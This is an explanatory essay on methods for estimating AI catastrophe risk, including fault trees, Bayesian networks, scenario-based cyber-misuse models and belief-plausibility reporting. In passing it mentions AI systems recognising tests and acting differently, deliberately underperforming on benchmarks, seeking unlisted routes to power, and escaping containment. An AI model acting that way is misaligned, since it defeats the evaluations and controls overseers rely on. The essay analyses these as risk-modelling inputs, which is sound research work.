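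The estimate of total risk has to come from outside the PRA. For rockets, Everett and Dezfuli use the historical record. Failure rates have levelled off at around 1 in 200 launches, so it is reasonable to doubt that a new rocket will do better than about 1 in 500, whatever its PRA shows. They adjust this outside estimate in light of the PRA, using a judgement about how much of the risk PRAs usually capture. In their example, the outside estimate is 30%, the PRA gives 10%, and analysts expect a PRA to capture about 30% of the risk, which gives an adjusted total of 32%.

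The total barely changes because a PRA that finds 30% of the risk would show roughly 10% if the true total were 30%. The two outside judgements therefore largely determine the result. If both come from the same history of rocket failures, the analyst may be counting that evidence twice. Everett and Dezfuli present the example as a proof of concept, and the 32% is not a measurement.

The method becomes more useful when there are tests and operating records to update it. Suppose a new rocket has a 1% risk per flight from known causes. The risk from unknown causes is equally likely to be 10% or 0.5%, which averages 5.25%. If the rocket then completes 20 flights, the analyst can compare how likely that record was in each case:

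0.9²⁰ = 12%

0.995²⁰ = 90%

After 20 more flights, the chance that the rocket has the higher unknown risk falls from 50% to about 12%, and the average unknown risk falls to 1.6%. The flights hardly change the 1%, which is based on long records for each component, so the total drops from 6.2% to 2.6%.

AI has no record of similar events from which to estimate the total probability at the top of the tree. Lower levels are more promising, because developers can test a particular monitor thousands of times and reduce its unknown-cause term if it keeps working. But those results may not hold outside testing, since an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently.

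The level at which analysts add the allowance also matters, because an allowance inside a step cannot cover a route that avoids the step. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, each with a probability of 50%, which gives a total of 12.5%. If each step also has a 10% chance of happening through some unlisted cause, its probability rises to 55% and the total to about 17%. A 5% chance of catastrophe by a route that bypasses all three steps would raise the total to about 21%, but the estimate will reflect this only if the analyst includes a separate term for such routes at the top level.

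For AI, a forecaster might use a direct estimate of catastrophe as the total. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65% and his premises multiplied to 44%, so the formula gives 0.21 / 0.56, or about 38%, for routes outside the premises. He probably doesn't believe that figure, because he suspected that dividing the question had made his product too low. The formula assigns the whole gap to unknown causes, even if some of it comes from misjudging the premises. If someone's direct estimate is lower than the product, the formula gives a negative probability, which at least shows that the two estimates conflict.

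### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's correction, which the earlier one-in-a-billion example used, covers mistakes in the argument as well as missing causes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 5% chance of AI catastrophe. The forecaster thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on learning that it was flawed. The overall estimate is:

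0.05 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.035 + 0.060 = 0.095

The result is 9.5%, and most of it comes from the case where the model is flawed, meaning that it is a bad guide to the risk. Its steps might divide the possible futures badly, or its author might have misunderstood how AI systems work. A premise turning out false does not by itself make the model flawed, because a sound model already allows for that by giving the premise a probability below 100%.

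An obvious objection is that the 20% is a guess. The forecaster has to say how likely catastrophe would be if the main reason for the estimate were wrong, without knowing what was wrong with it. The answer depends heavily on this figure:

| Chance of catastrophe if the model is flawed | Total if the model is 90% likely to be sound | Total if 70% likely | Total if 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
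| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 27.5% |

But leaving the term out is also a guess. A forecaster who reports 5% as the overall chance of catastrophe assumes either that the model is certainly sound or that the chance would still be 5% if it were unsound. Everett and Dezfuli similarly argue that an analyst who omits unknown causes in PRA makes the most optimistic assumption possible, which is that the list of causes is complete.

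The reply is right that the guess is unavoidable, but that doesn't make 20% a good guess. A forecaster can choose 50% to get a frightening total or 1% to get a reassuring one. The correction can also lower an estimate, as the first row shows, because a flawed model may have exaggerated the danger. A forecaster who uses the correction should therefore justify the second figure independently of the model, for example with a direct estimate made before building it.

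Repeated trials would help here as well. If 30 out of 100 similar models of other events had proved badly wrong, 70% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next one was sound. The outcomes of those 30 events would also suggest what to expect when a model fails. No such record exists for chained models of AI catastrophe, so both the 70% and the 20% have to come from judgement.

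## Fault trees and Bayesian networks for AI risk

Because a fault tree works backward from the catastrophe, it handles several routes more naturally than a chain does. An OR gate joins the routes, so any one of them can cause the catastrophe and each can add to its total probability.

### A tree with three routes

Let the top event be any existential catastrophe caused by AI. One route is Carlsmith's chain, with a probability of 5%. His report deliberately leaves out two others, the misuse of obedient AI systems and a gradual loss of control to machines that never try to take it. For illustration, suppose misuse has a probability of 2% and gradual loss of control 3%.

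If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.097

The total is 9.7%, almost twice the figure for the chain. The analyst can also add an undeveloped branch, which has a probability but no listed causes, to stand for routes that nobody has described. This is Everett and Dezfuli's residual term, placed at the top of the tree. If it has a probability of 5%, the total becomes:

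1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.142

The tree provides no basis for choosing that last 5%, and the total depends heavily on it. Using 1% instead would make the total 10.6%, and using 20% would make it 27.8%. But readers can see the guess and replace it, which they can't do when a forecaster reports only the product of a chain.

The tree has four minimal cut sets. One contains all six of Carlsmith's premises, and the other three contain a single event each. Misuse is one of these single events, so it appears sufficient to cause catastrophe, but only because nobody has broken it down. It might require that a group gains access to a dangerous system (20%), tries to use it for mass harm (25%) and overcomes society's defences (40%). These probabilities multiply to the same 2%, so the total does not change, but the analyst can now see three places to intervene.

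Unlike a single chain, the tree also lets analysts compare routes. Halving the probability of any step in Carlsmith's chain lowers the total from 14.2% to 12.0%, while halving the probability of a step in the misuse route lowers it only to 13.3%. But this result depends on the guesses, and would reverse if the misuse route had a probability of 8%.

### When the routes share a cause

The three routes are unlikely to be independent, but dependence affects their total less than it would in a chain. The total must be between 5% and 10%, however the routes are related. It would be 5% if misuse and gradual loss of control happened only in futures where Carlsmith's chain also came true, and 10% if no two routes ever happened in the same future.

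A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause, which matters more when new evidence arrives. Each node represents something uncertain and has a list of possible states. Arrows run to it from the nodes that its probabilities depend on, and a table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states in those earlier nodes. The gates in a fault tree are a special case in which the tables contain only zeros and ones.

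Suppose that government oversight of AI developers is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that it affects all three routes:

| | Weak oversight | Strong oversight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's chain | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Misuse | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Gradual loss of control | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| At least one of the three | 16.6% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

The average total is 9.5%, close to the 9.7% for independent routes. If a serious AI accident occurs, of a kind that has a 60% chance under weak oversight and 20% under strong oversight, the probability that oversight is weak rises from 50% to 75%. This raises the estimates for all three routes, including those the accident did not involve, and the total rises to 13.1%.

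We can expect guaranteed strong oversight to lower the risk to 2.5%, as the table seems to imply, only if oversight itself causes the difference in risk. If weak oversight is mainly a result of a careless society, new rules might reduce the risk much less.

### Gates that nobody is sure about

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI catastrophe. In their scenario, people build a system that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. It gains enough power to dominate the world, then uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

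1. AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People create a system able to begin the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
5. The system does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum's tree is a chain of six conditions at the top, with alternatives inside the steps. For example, the first system might have a new design or emulate a human brain, and a catch-all branch covers any other kind. The tree has several catch-all branches, but all of them sit below the six conditions, so they cannot cover a catastrophe that avoids one of the six, such as a gradual loss of control without any self-improving system. Barrett and Baum chose this narrow scope openly.

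Barrett and Baum did not always know which gate to draw. Developers might protect a system in advance by giving it safe goals, making its goals stable, leaving it open to correction or taking some other measure. If any one of these is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate, but if all four are necessary, a single failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum marked this gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability.

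Suppose each of four measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that safety fails is 0.8% if all four must fail (an AND gate) and 76% if one failure is enough (an OR gate). If the two structures are equally likely, the chance is 38%. In this example, doubt about the structure matters far more than doubt about whether the 30% should be 20% or 40%.

The same ambiguity can occur in the wording of an argument. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence requires both to fail. If each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% on the first reading and 25% on the second. The second reading fits their definition of containment better, since either protection would be enough to stop the system from gaining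 dominance.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, so their model maps causes and possible interventions but does not estimate the risk. They consider three kinds of attempt to make goals safe, five ways for each to fail, and two stages at which the failure could happen. Encouraging safety research could therefore affect 30 separate failures, and anyone quantifying its benefit would have to judge each effect.

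Barrett and Baum argue that established methods can be applied to superintelligence despite its novelty, because it still involves people, technology and sequences of events, as other technological risks do. This is a good defence of drawing a fault tree but a weaker defence of adding numbers to it, because nobody has a failure rate for attempts to make a superintelligence's goals safe. They accept that such numbers are very uncertain, but think this calls for care rather than giving up on quantification.

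### Adding experts' disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarizes an attempt to map much more of the debate. The project's model builds on an earlier diagram of the main disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and draws on published work and discussions with experts. It covers different ways to reach advanced AI, how quickly advanced AI might improve, whether training might produce systems with goals of their own, and how much safety research could help.

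These hypotheses lead to several kinds of failure, including AI takeover and a broader loss of control. The software can calculate the probability of each failure from probabilities entered for the hypotheses. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a demonstration version used Carlsmith's model as its "inside view" and combined it with estimates from outside the model.

The team found that it could not simply ask experts for the inputs. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, explains that asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is unhelpful if people mean different things by the term or reject the concept. The team therefore developed a card-sorting exercise in which experts group AI safety terms and explain their choices. When the post appeared, the team had tried its new methods only internally, and its map was much further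 along than its numerical estimates.

MTAIR also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as whether the model has the right structure, whether long-term forecasting is reliable, and whether there are unknown unknowns. If forecasting is unreliable, users should trust the model's results less. But they still have to choose another estimate to give weight to, as they would when correcting for a possibly flawed argument. A larger model does not remove the need to make that choice.

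### Searching for missing branches

Barrett and Baum took their tree from published arguments, and MTAIR relied heavily on them too. Both could therefore miss whatever earlier writers had missed. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to search more systematically by starting from the features of an AI system. They sort these into four categories:

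- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about subjects such as biology or cybersecurity.
- **Affordances:** the tools, access and surroundings that let it act.
- **Impact domains:** the people, institutions or parts of nature that it could harm.

The categories divide into narrower groups and then into individual hazards. Assessors imagine one feature at a time at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged. They might ask what harm becomes possible if the system becomes much better at coordinating complex reasoning but its access to tools stays the same. They also consider harm from a system succeeding at something dangerous or failing at something useful, and features that are dangerous only in combination.

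For each hazard they find, assessors trace how it could lead to harm, working forward from the system and backward from the harm. They then place its likelihood and severity in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. They can draw on tests of the system, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave and expert judgement. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The method addresses a weakness in how people fill in fault trees. In the studies of the car that won't start, people underrated missing causes mainly because they did not think of them, and a list of categories can help people think of them. To test the method directly, researchers could ask two teams to assess the same AI system, give only one team the taxonomy, and compare which serious hazards each team missed.

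Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they give examples of individual hazards and expect assessors to add more. They also choose breadth over precision, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible when the aim is to find neglected dangers, but it limits what assessors can conclude from the final figures.

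Suppose one likelihood band runs from 1% to 10%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5.1% would fall in that band, and so would the 9.9% that follows if his first two premises are true, so the rating would not show that the estimate had nearly doubled. The small tree's totals of 9.7% and 14.2% would get different ratings, although the second is only about 46% higher than the first.

The taxonomy's categories also overlap on purpose, so that assessors can find a hazard from several directions, but this can cause double counting. If two assessors describe the same 2% hazard under different headings and an analyst treats the two entries as independent, the combined figure will be almost 4%. A fault tree can remove the duplicate only if someone recognises that both entries describe the same event.

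### Updating a network on evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian networks to a narrower problem, the thresholds that AI companies publish for dangerous cyber abilities. Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger extra safeguards, but many are yes-or-no limits that depend on vague words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A network could instead give the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and update them as evidence arrives.

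The evidence would come from tests of AI models, records of attacks, reports on criminal activity and expert judgement. Analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of some attack at 10%, with a weight of 20 cases, which counts as 2 successes in 20. If 5 of the next 30 real attempts succeed, the estimate becomes 7 in 50, or 14%. With a weight of 200 cases, the estimate would rise only to about 11%.

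This works well where attempts are frequent. For a node such as "AI systems permanently disempower humanity", a real case would come too late for people to use, so the expert's estimate is never directly tested. Evidence about other nodes can still change it, but only through links that experts also had to estimate.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to steal information or gain access to a computer. In their network, nodes such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters determine whether an employee opens a malicious email. They present only the network's structure and do not calculate a risk from it.

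Two results they cite show why the calculation would be hard. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked a link in personalised messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An AI model in the same study detected 97.25% of phishing messages without false alarms. If that model filtered every email, multiplying the remaining 2.75% by 54% would suggest only 1.5% of attacks succeed.

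But the network needs the click rate for messages that get past the filter, which may be more convincing than average. Attackers can also rewrite their messages until more get through. If half did, the success rate would be 27%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists yet for turning test results into probabilities like these.

They argue that networks can nevertheless help where data are scarce, citing their use in ecology and in assessing rare ship collisions. Analysts can build a network without a history of catastrophes by modeling the conditions that would lead to one. Even if the network predicts poorly, building it makes people state what would have to be true for the event to happen. This last point is convincing, but the examples offer less support for the probability estimates. Ship collisions are rare, but they do happen and can be used to correct a model,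 whereas no AI catastrophe has happened.

The same paper proposes several ways to check a network, including testing whether it would have predicted later attacks from earlier data. One attack that could be used is a 2025 spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This would be a useful test if the modellers did not design the network with the campaign in mind. In a network that models catastrophe, only the early parts could be tested this way.

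### Loops, large tables and systems that adapt

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but many of the processes that matter for AI risk contain feedback loops. For example, accidents lead to regulation, which changes the chance of further accidents. Better filters lead attackers to change their messages, and defenders then change the filters again.

Analysts can get around this by giving each period its own copy of the nodes, so that an accident in one year affects regulation in the next. This makes the network much larger. With a copy for each month of a year, 20 nodes become 240. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues consider such models feasible but warn that these add many more uncertain numbers. They suggest instead either updating a simpler model often or simulating attackers and defenders as they respond to each other.

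The probability tables can also become too large to fill in. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations. Ten causes have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Analysts can shrink the table by assuming that each cause has its own separate chance of producing the effect. Ten causes then need only ten numbers, plus another residual term for the chance that the effect happens without any of them. This shortcut fails when causes are dangerous only in combination, which Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to look for, among other things.

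A larger problem is that an AI system, unlike a mechanical part such as a valve, can find failure paths that its assessors did not. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They conclude that an analyst cannot simply combine fixed failure rates for the parts, because the system may discover and exploit new weaknesses.

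This also affects the value of safeguards. In the small tree, a safeguard that halves the probability of Carlsmith's chain lowers the total from 14.2% to 12.0%. Suppose that half of the probability it removes moves to unlisted routes, because capable systems look for other ways to gain power. The undeveloped branch then rises from 5% to 6.25%, and the total falls only to 13.1%. The safeguard loses about half its benefit, and an analyst who left out the undeveloped branch would miss this loss.

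Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeated assessments, searches for new kinds of failure, and a generous allowance for what remains unknown. They also suggest using language models to propose hazards and having people select the useful ones. This could make the search much faster, but models with similar training may overlook the same hazards. The workshop paper raises a related concern that language models used in place of human experts to produce the estimates would resemble the systems they assess and might be biased in ways that are hard to detect.

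The workshop paper also recommends keeping several models with different structures. Users can be more confident when the models agree, and any disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Models can give very different total probabilities and still agree on the best intervention. In the small tree, for example, halving the probability of a step in Carlsmith's chain reduces the total more than halving one in the misuse route, with or without the undeveloped branch.

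Weather forecasters combine models in this way and give more weight to those with better track records. Models of AI catastrophe have no track records, so the weights would be a matter of judgement. Agreement among the models would also be weak evidence if they were all based on the same published scenarios, because they would tend to leave out the same paths to failure.

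## Separate scenarios and stated ignorance

An analyst can choose a few concrete scenarios, estimate each one in detail, and say separately how much they leave uncovered, rather than fit every route to catastrophe into one model. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed a method of this kind and tried it mainly on cybercrime, where attacks are common enough to provide some data.

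### From a scenario to an estimate of damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Analysts list types of attacker, target and attack, then choose the combinations that matter most. Their lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. They favour attacks that are already common and drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems.
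2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. They estimate these numbers for attackers who don't use AI, relying on incident reports, published statistics and expert review.
4. They choose measurable signs of what an AI system can do, mainly scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
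5. They ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range of possible annual damage.

The second step amounts to a formula:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

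Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the damage triples to $60 million. The four numbers grow by factors of 1.2, 1.25, 1.6 and 1.25. Because these factors multiply to produce the total increase, SaferAI divides the increase among them in proportion to their logarithms, which here attributes 43% of it to the higher success rate.

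The chance of success is itself a chained estimate. The team takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step in the scenario does, and experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous one has succeeded. The team leaves out steps that help an attacker but aren't required, so it doesn't treat optional conditions as necessary.

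Murray and colleagues also discuss how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow steps are easier to judge and to match with a benchmark, but they can leave out routes. An expert estimating whether a government's hackers could get into a network can use knowledge of how such attacks usually turn out, whatever the method, but can't do so if asked only about deceptive emails and stolen passwords. The team therefore keeps a step whole if there are data on how often attackers achieve it but not on how they do so.

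Where the model does list alternative methods, an OR gate joins them. An OR gate normally includes a "leak", or residual term, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If an attacker can try two independent methods that each work 30% of the time, the chance of getting in is 51%, and a 10% leak would raise it to 56%. If trying one method rules out the other, perhaps because the target would notice, the chance without a leak is only 30%.

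Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so an optimist's answers stay together. Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's premises drew each answer separately and lost this link between one person's answers.

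To test the review process, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and deliberate errors are probably easier to catch than unintentional ones.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable governments, and include infrastructure sabotage and ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The AI benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

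In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four numbers in the formula was the main cause of the increases across all the scenarios.

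The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, spying and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of this decrease may come from how the team collected estimates. For most scenarios, it had a language model play five security experts, and these simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the figures without AI. A narrower range can leave out rare, very expensive outcomes, which lowers the average. If nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, the average is $5.9 million, but leaving out the tenth lowers it to $1 million.

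Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. The simulated experts' probabilities for the same scenario were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

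Such gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would fall by a factor of about 37. In the actual results, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, so the results for the other eight scenarios could be much too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

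GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers a narrower danger, malicious programs that spread by themselves and damage data. It reports a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, who considered what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite hacking tools. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures assume attackers have this ability, so an overall forecast would also need the probability that AI gives it to them.

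### What the scenarios leave uncovered

SaferAI's models give no total for all AI-assisted cybercrime. The team found that people could judge a scenario credibly only if it was detailed, but adding detail made each scenario cover less. To compare the results with a limit on total damage, Murray and colleagues propose estimating what share of the total risk the scenarios cover. If society will accept $10 billion of damage a year and the modelled scenarios account for 40% of all damage, their share of the limit is $4 billion. Past losses can suggest that percentage for ordinary cybercrime, but not for AI catastrophe.

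Choosing scenarios by how common they already are also tends to exclude new dangers. Experts suggested to Murray and colleagues that AI agents might one day attack self-driving vehicles with AI-powered worms. The team thinks such novel attacks probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. Although that assumption is fair for a year of cybercrime, it is a poor one for an unprecedented catastrophe that may be decades away.

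The team accepts that wholly unforeseen threats need a different kind of model. It had expected its six steps to work for loss of control over AI, but a project member commented on the SaferAI summary that the team was taking a much more qualitative approach to that risk.

Some errors would affect every scenario at once. If benchmarks understate what AI systems can do, perhaps because a system deliberately performs badly on them, all nine estimates will be too low, and adding more scenarios would not correct them. The models also hold defences constant as AI improves, which could make the estimates too high.

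A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that it would be better to ask experts directly about total damage, because they can allow for effects that a formula multiplying four separate numbers leaves out. For example, attacks might become more common once they were profitable, and companies would spend more on defence as their losses grew. The reader added that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they probably disagree about the model, which the organisers chose.

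The SaferAI team member replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate only the total may be imagining different events. A total also doesn't reveal which defences would help most. These are good reasons to build the model, but they don't show that its total is more accurate. The team would like to use both methods and compare the results, but has not had the time or money to do so.

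### Linking the steps of a scenario

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) describes a Markov chain as one of two ways to represent dependence between the parts of a scenario. The system moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and the probability of the next state depends on the current one. Introducing AI might make minor failures rarer but add a small chance of going directly to a major one.

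The other is a copula, a function that joins several probability distributions without changing any of them. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. A copula leaves both figures at 10% and sets the chance that both fail together, which can be anything from zero to 10%. If the failures are independent, that chance is 1%. With a common type, the Gaussian copula, it is about 3.2% if the correlation is 0.5. SaferAI left copulas out of its cybercrime models because experts would have had to estimate the correlations as well, and poor estimates might have cancelled the benefit.

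Perrier tries both methods on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Since there is little data on AI failures, Perrier starts from distributions for similar processes without AI, then adds a small chance of an extreme failure. The results are in arbitrary units of cost or delay:

| | No AI | AI in some stages | AI in all three stages |
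|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: chance that the total exceeds 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Copula: average of the worst 5% of cases | 50 | 45 | 63 |
| Markov chain: chance that the total exceeds 100 | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| Markov chain: average of the worst 5% of cases | 130 | 166 | 211 |

In the copula model, using AI throughout makes bad results rarer but the very worst ones more severe. In the Markov model, it makes bad results both more common and more severe. The inputs are invented, so neither result is evidence about real AI systems. But comparing the two shows how much the answer depends on the choice of model, which one model alone would not have shown.

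### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced systems, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop paper that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods for both tasks but does not define that phrase, and that experts do not agree on what it should mean.

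One company could therefore analyse loss of control with a fault tree and another with a few scenarios, and regulators would find the results hard to compare. Companies could also lower the risk they report by modelling fewer scenarios. A list of hazards that every company must analyse, like those some nuclear regulators set, would reduce both problems, though it could include only dangers already identified.

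### Stories without probabilities

Most published scenarios of AI catastrophe don't include probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that scenario building and probability estimation often develop separately.

A story can reveal a path to failure that an analyst working from past data would miss. An author can describe AI agents attacking self-driving vehicles without knowing a failure rate, and an analyst can then add the attack to a fault tree. The author also has to decide who acts, what they want and what happens next, which can expose a gap in an argument.

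However, readers can't tell from a story alone whether its danger deserves more attention than other dangers. Its details can also make it seem more likely than it is, because of the conjunction fallacy. People may find "an AI system bribes an engineer, takes control of a power grid and blackmails the government" more convincing than "an AI system takes control of a power grid", because the bribe explains how the system got in.

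A danger can also be worth taking seriously even if any one story about it is improbable. If there are 1,000 ways for something to happen, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and no two can happen together, the total probability is 10%. Estimating the danger should therefore start with removing the details it doesn't depend on. In the power grid story, the bribe is one such detail, since the system might get in some other way.

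### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can hide how much the person giving it knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts also report how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The proposal uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that represents ignorance separately from chance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. The belief that the next throw will be a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces could have stars too. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of visible faces with a star.

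In general, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Two very different views of AI catastrophe can produce the same probability:

| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
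| An expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert with almost no evidence | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The probability formula assumes that the unknown part would turn out like the known part. For the die, this means the hidden faces have one star for every two blanks. Splitting the unknown part equally between the two outcomes instead gives 42% for the die and about 50% for the expert with almost no evidence. When evidence is this scarce, the probability depends mostly on what we assume about the missing part.

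The three numbers can also be used to describe the gap in a chained model. On Carlsmith's original figures, his premises lead to catastrophe in 5.1% of futures, and in another 0.3% all five factual premises hold without an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepted those figures but knew nothing about the remaining futures would have a belief of 5.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. If they were also sure that futures without APS systems were safe, the plausibility would fall to about 65%. Carlsmith makes only a small allowance for the other futures, which implies that he has reasons to think most of them safe, and a critic could ask how strong those reasons are.

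This way of reporting might also help explain why experts disagree. Lohn cites a study in which people sceptical of AI risk gave a 0.1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe and people concerned about it gave 25%. The two groups could in theory have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it.

Lohn thinks the two groups' beliefs probably did differ, because they relied on different arguments. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics pointed out that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. But neither group was asked in the study how much it thought it didn't know.

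### When the bounds are wide

One objection is that a range from 0.1% to 99.7% doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Narrower bounds can help with some choices but not others. Suppose analysts model one concrete scenario for each of the three routes in the earlier fault tree (takeover by power-seeking AI, misuse, and gradual loss of control). They give the scenarios probabilities of 2%, 0.5% and 1% respectively, so if the scenarios are independent, the chance of at least one is 3.5%. If they also have good evidence that catastrophe will not happen in 60% of futures, their belief is 3.5% and their plausibility is 40%.

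A precaution that would certainly prevent catastrophe is worthwhile at any probability from 3.5% to 40% if it costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would, and at none of them if it costs 50% as much. If it costs 10% as much, the answer depends on where in that range the probability lies, so people have to choose a best guess, decide how cautious to be, or look for evidence that would narrow the range.

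Lohn suggests that high plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. But almost any event that nobody understands has high plausibility, including a disaster caused by a precaution. Plausibility alone can't show which of these dangers deserves a response.

The answers may not be accurate either. Lohn admits that experts have had more practice with probabilities than with judging the strength of evidence, and that both are attempts to quantify something nobody can know. Probabilities can at least be checked against results over many forecasts, but no result can contradict an expert who claims complete ignorance about everything.

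### Combining experts who disagree

Researchers also disagree about how to combine experts' evidence. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn shows that the result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on which rule the analyst uses:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
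| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

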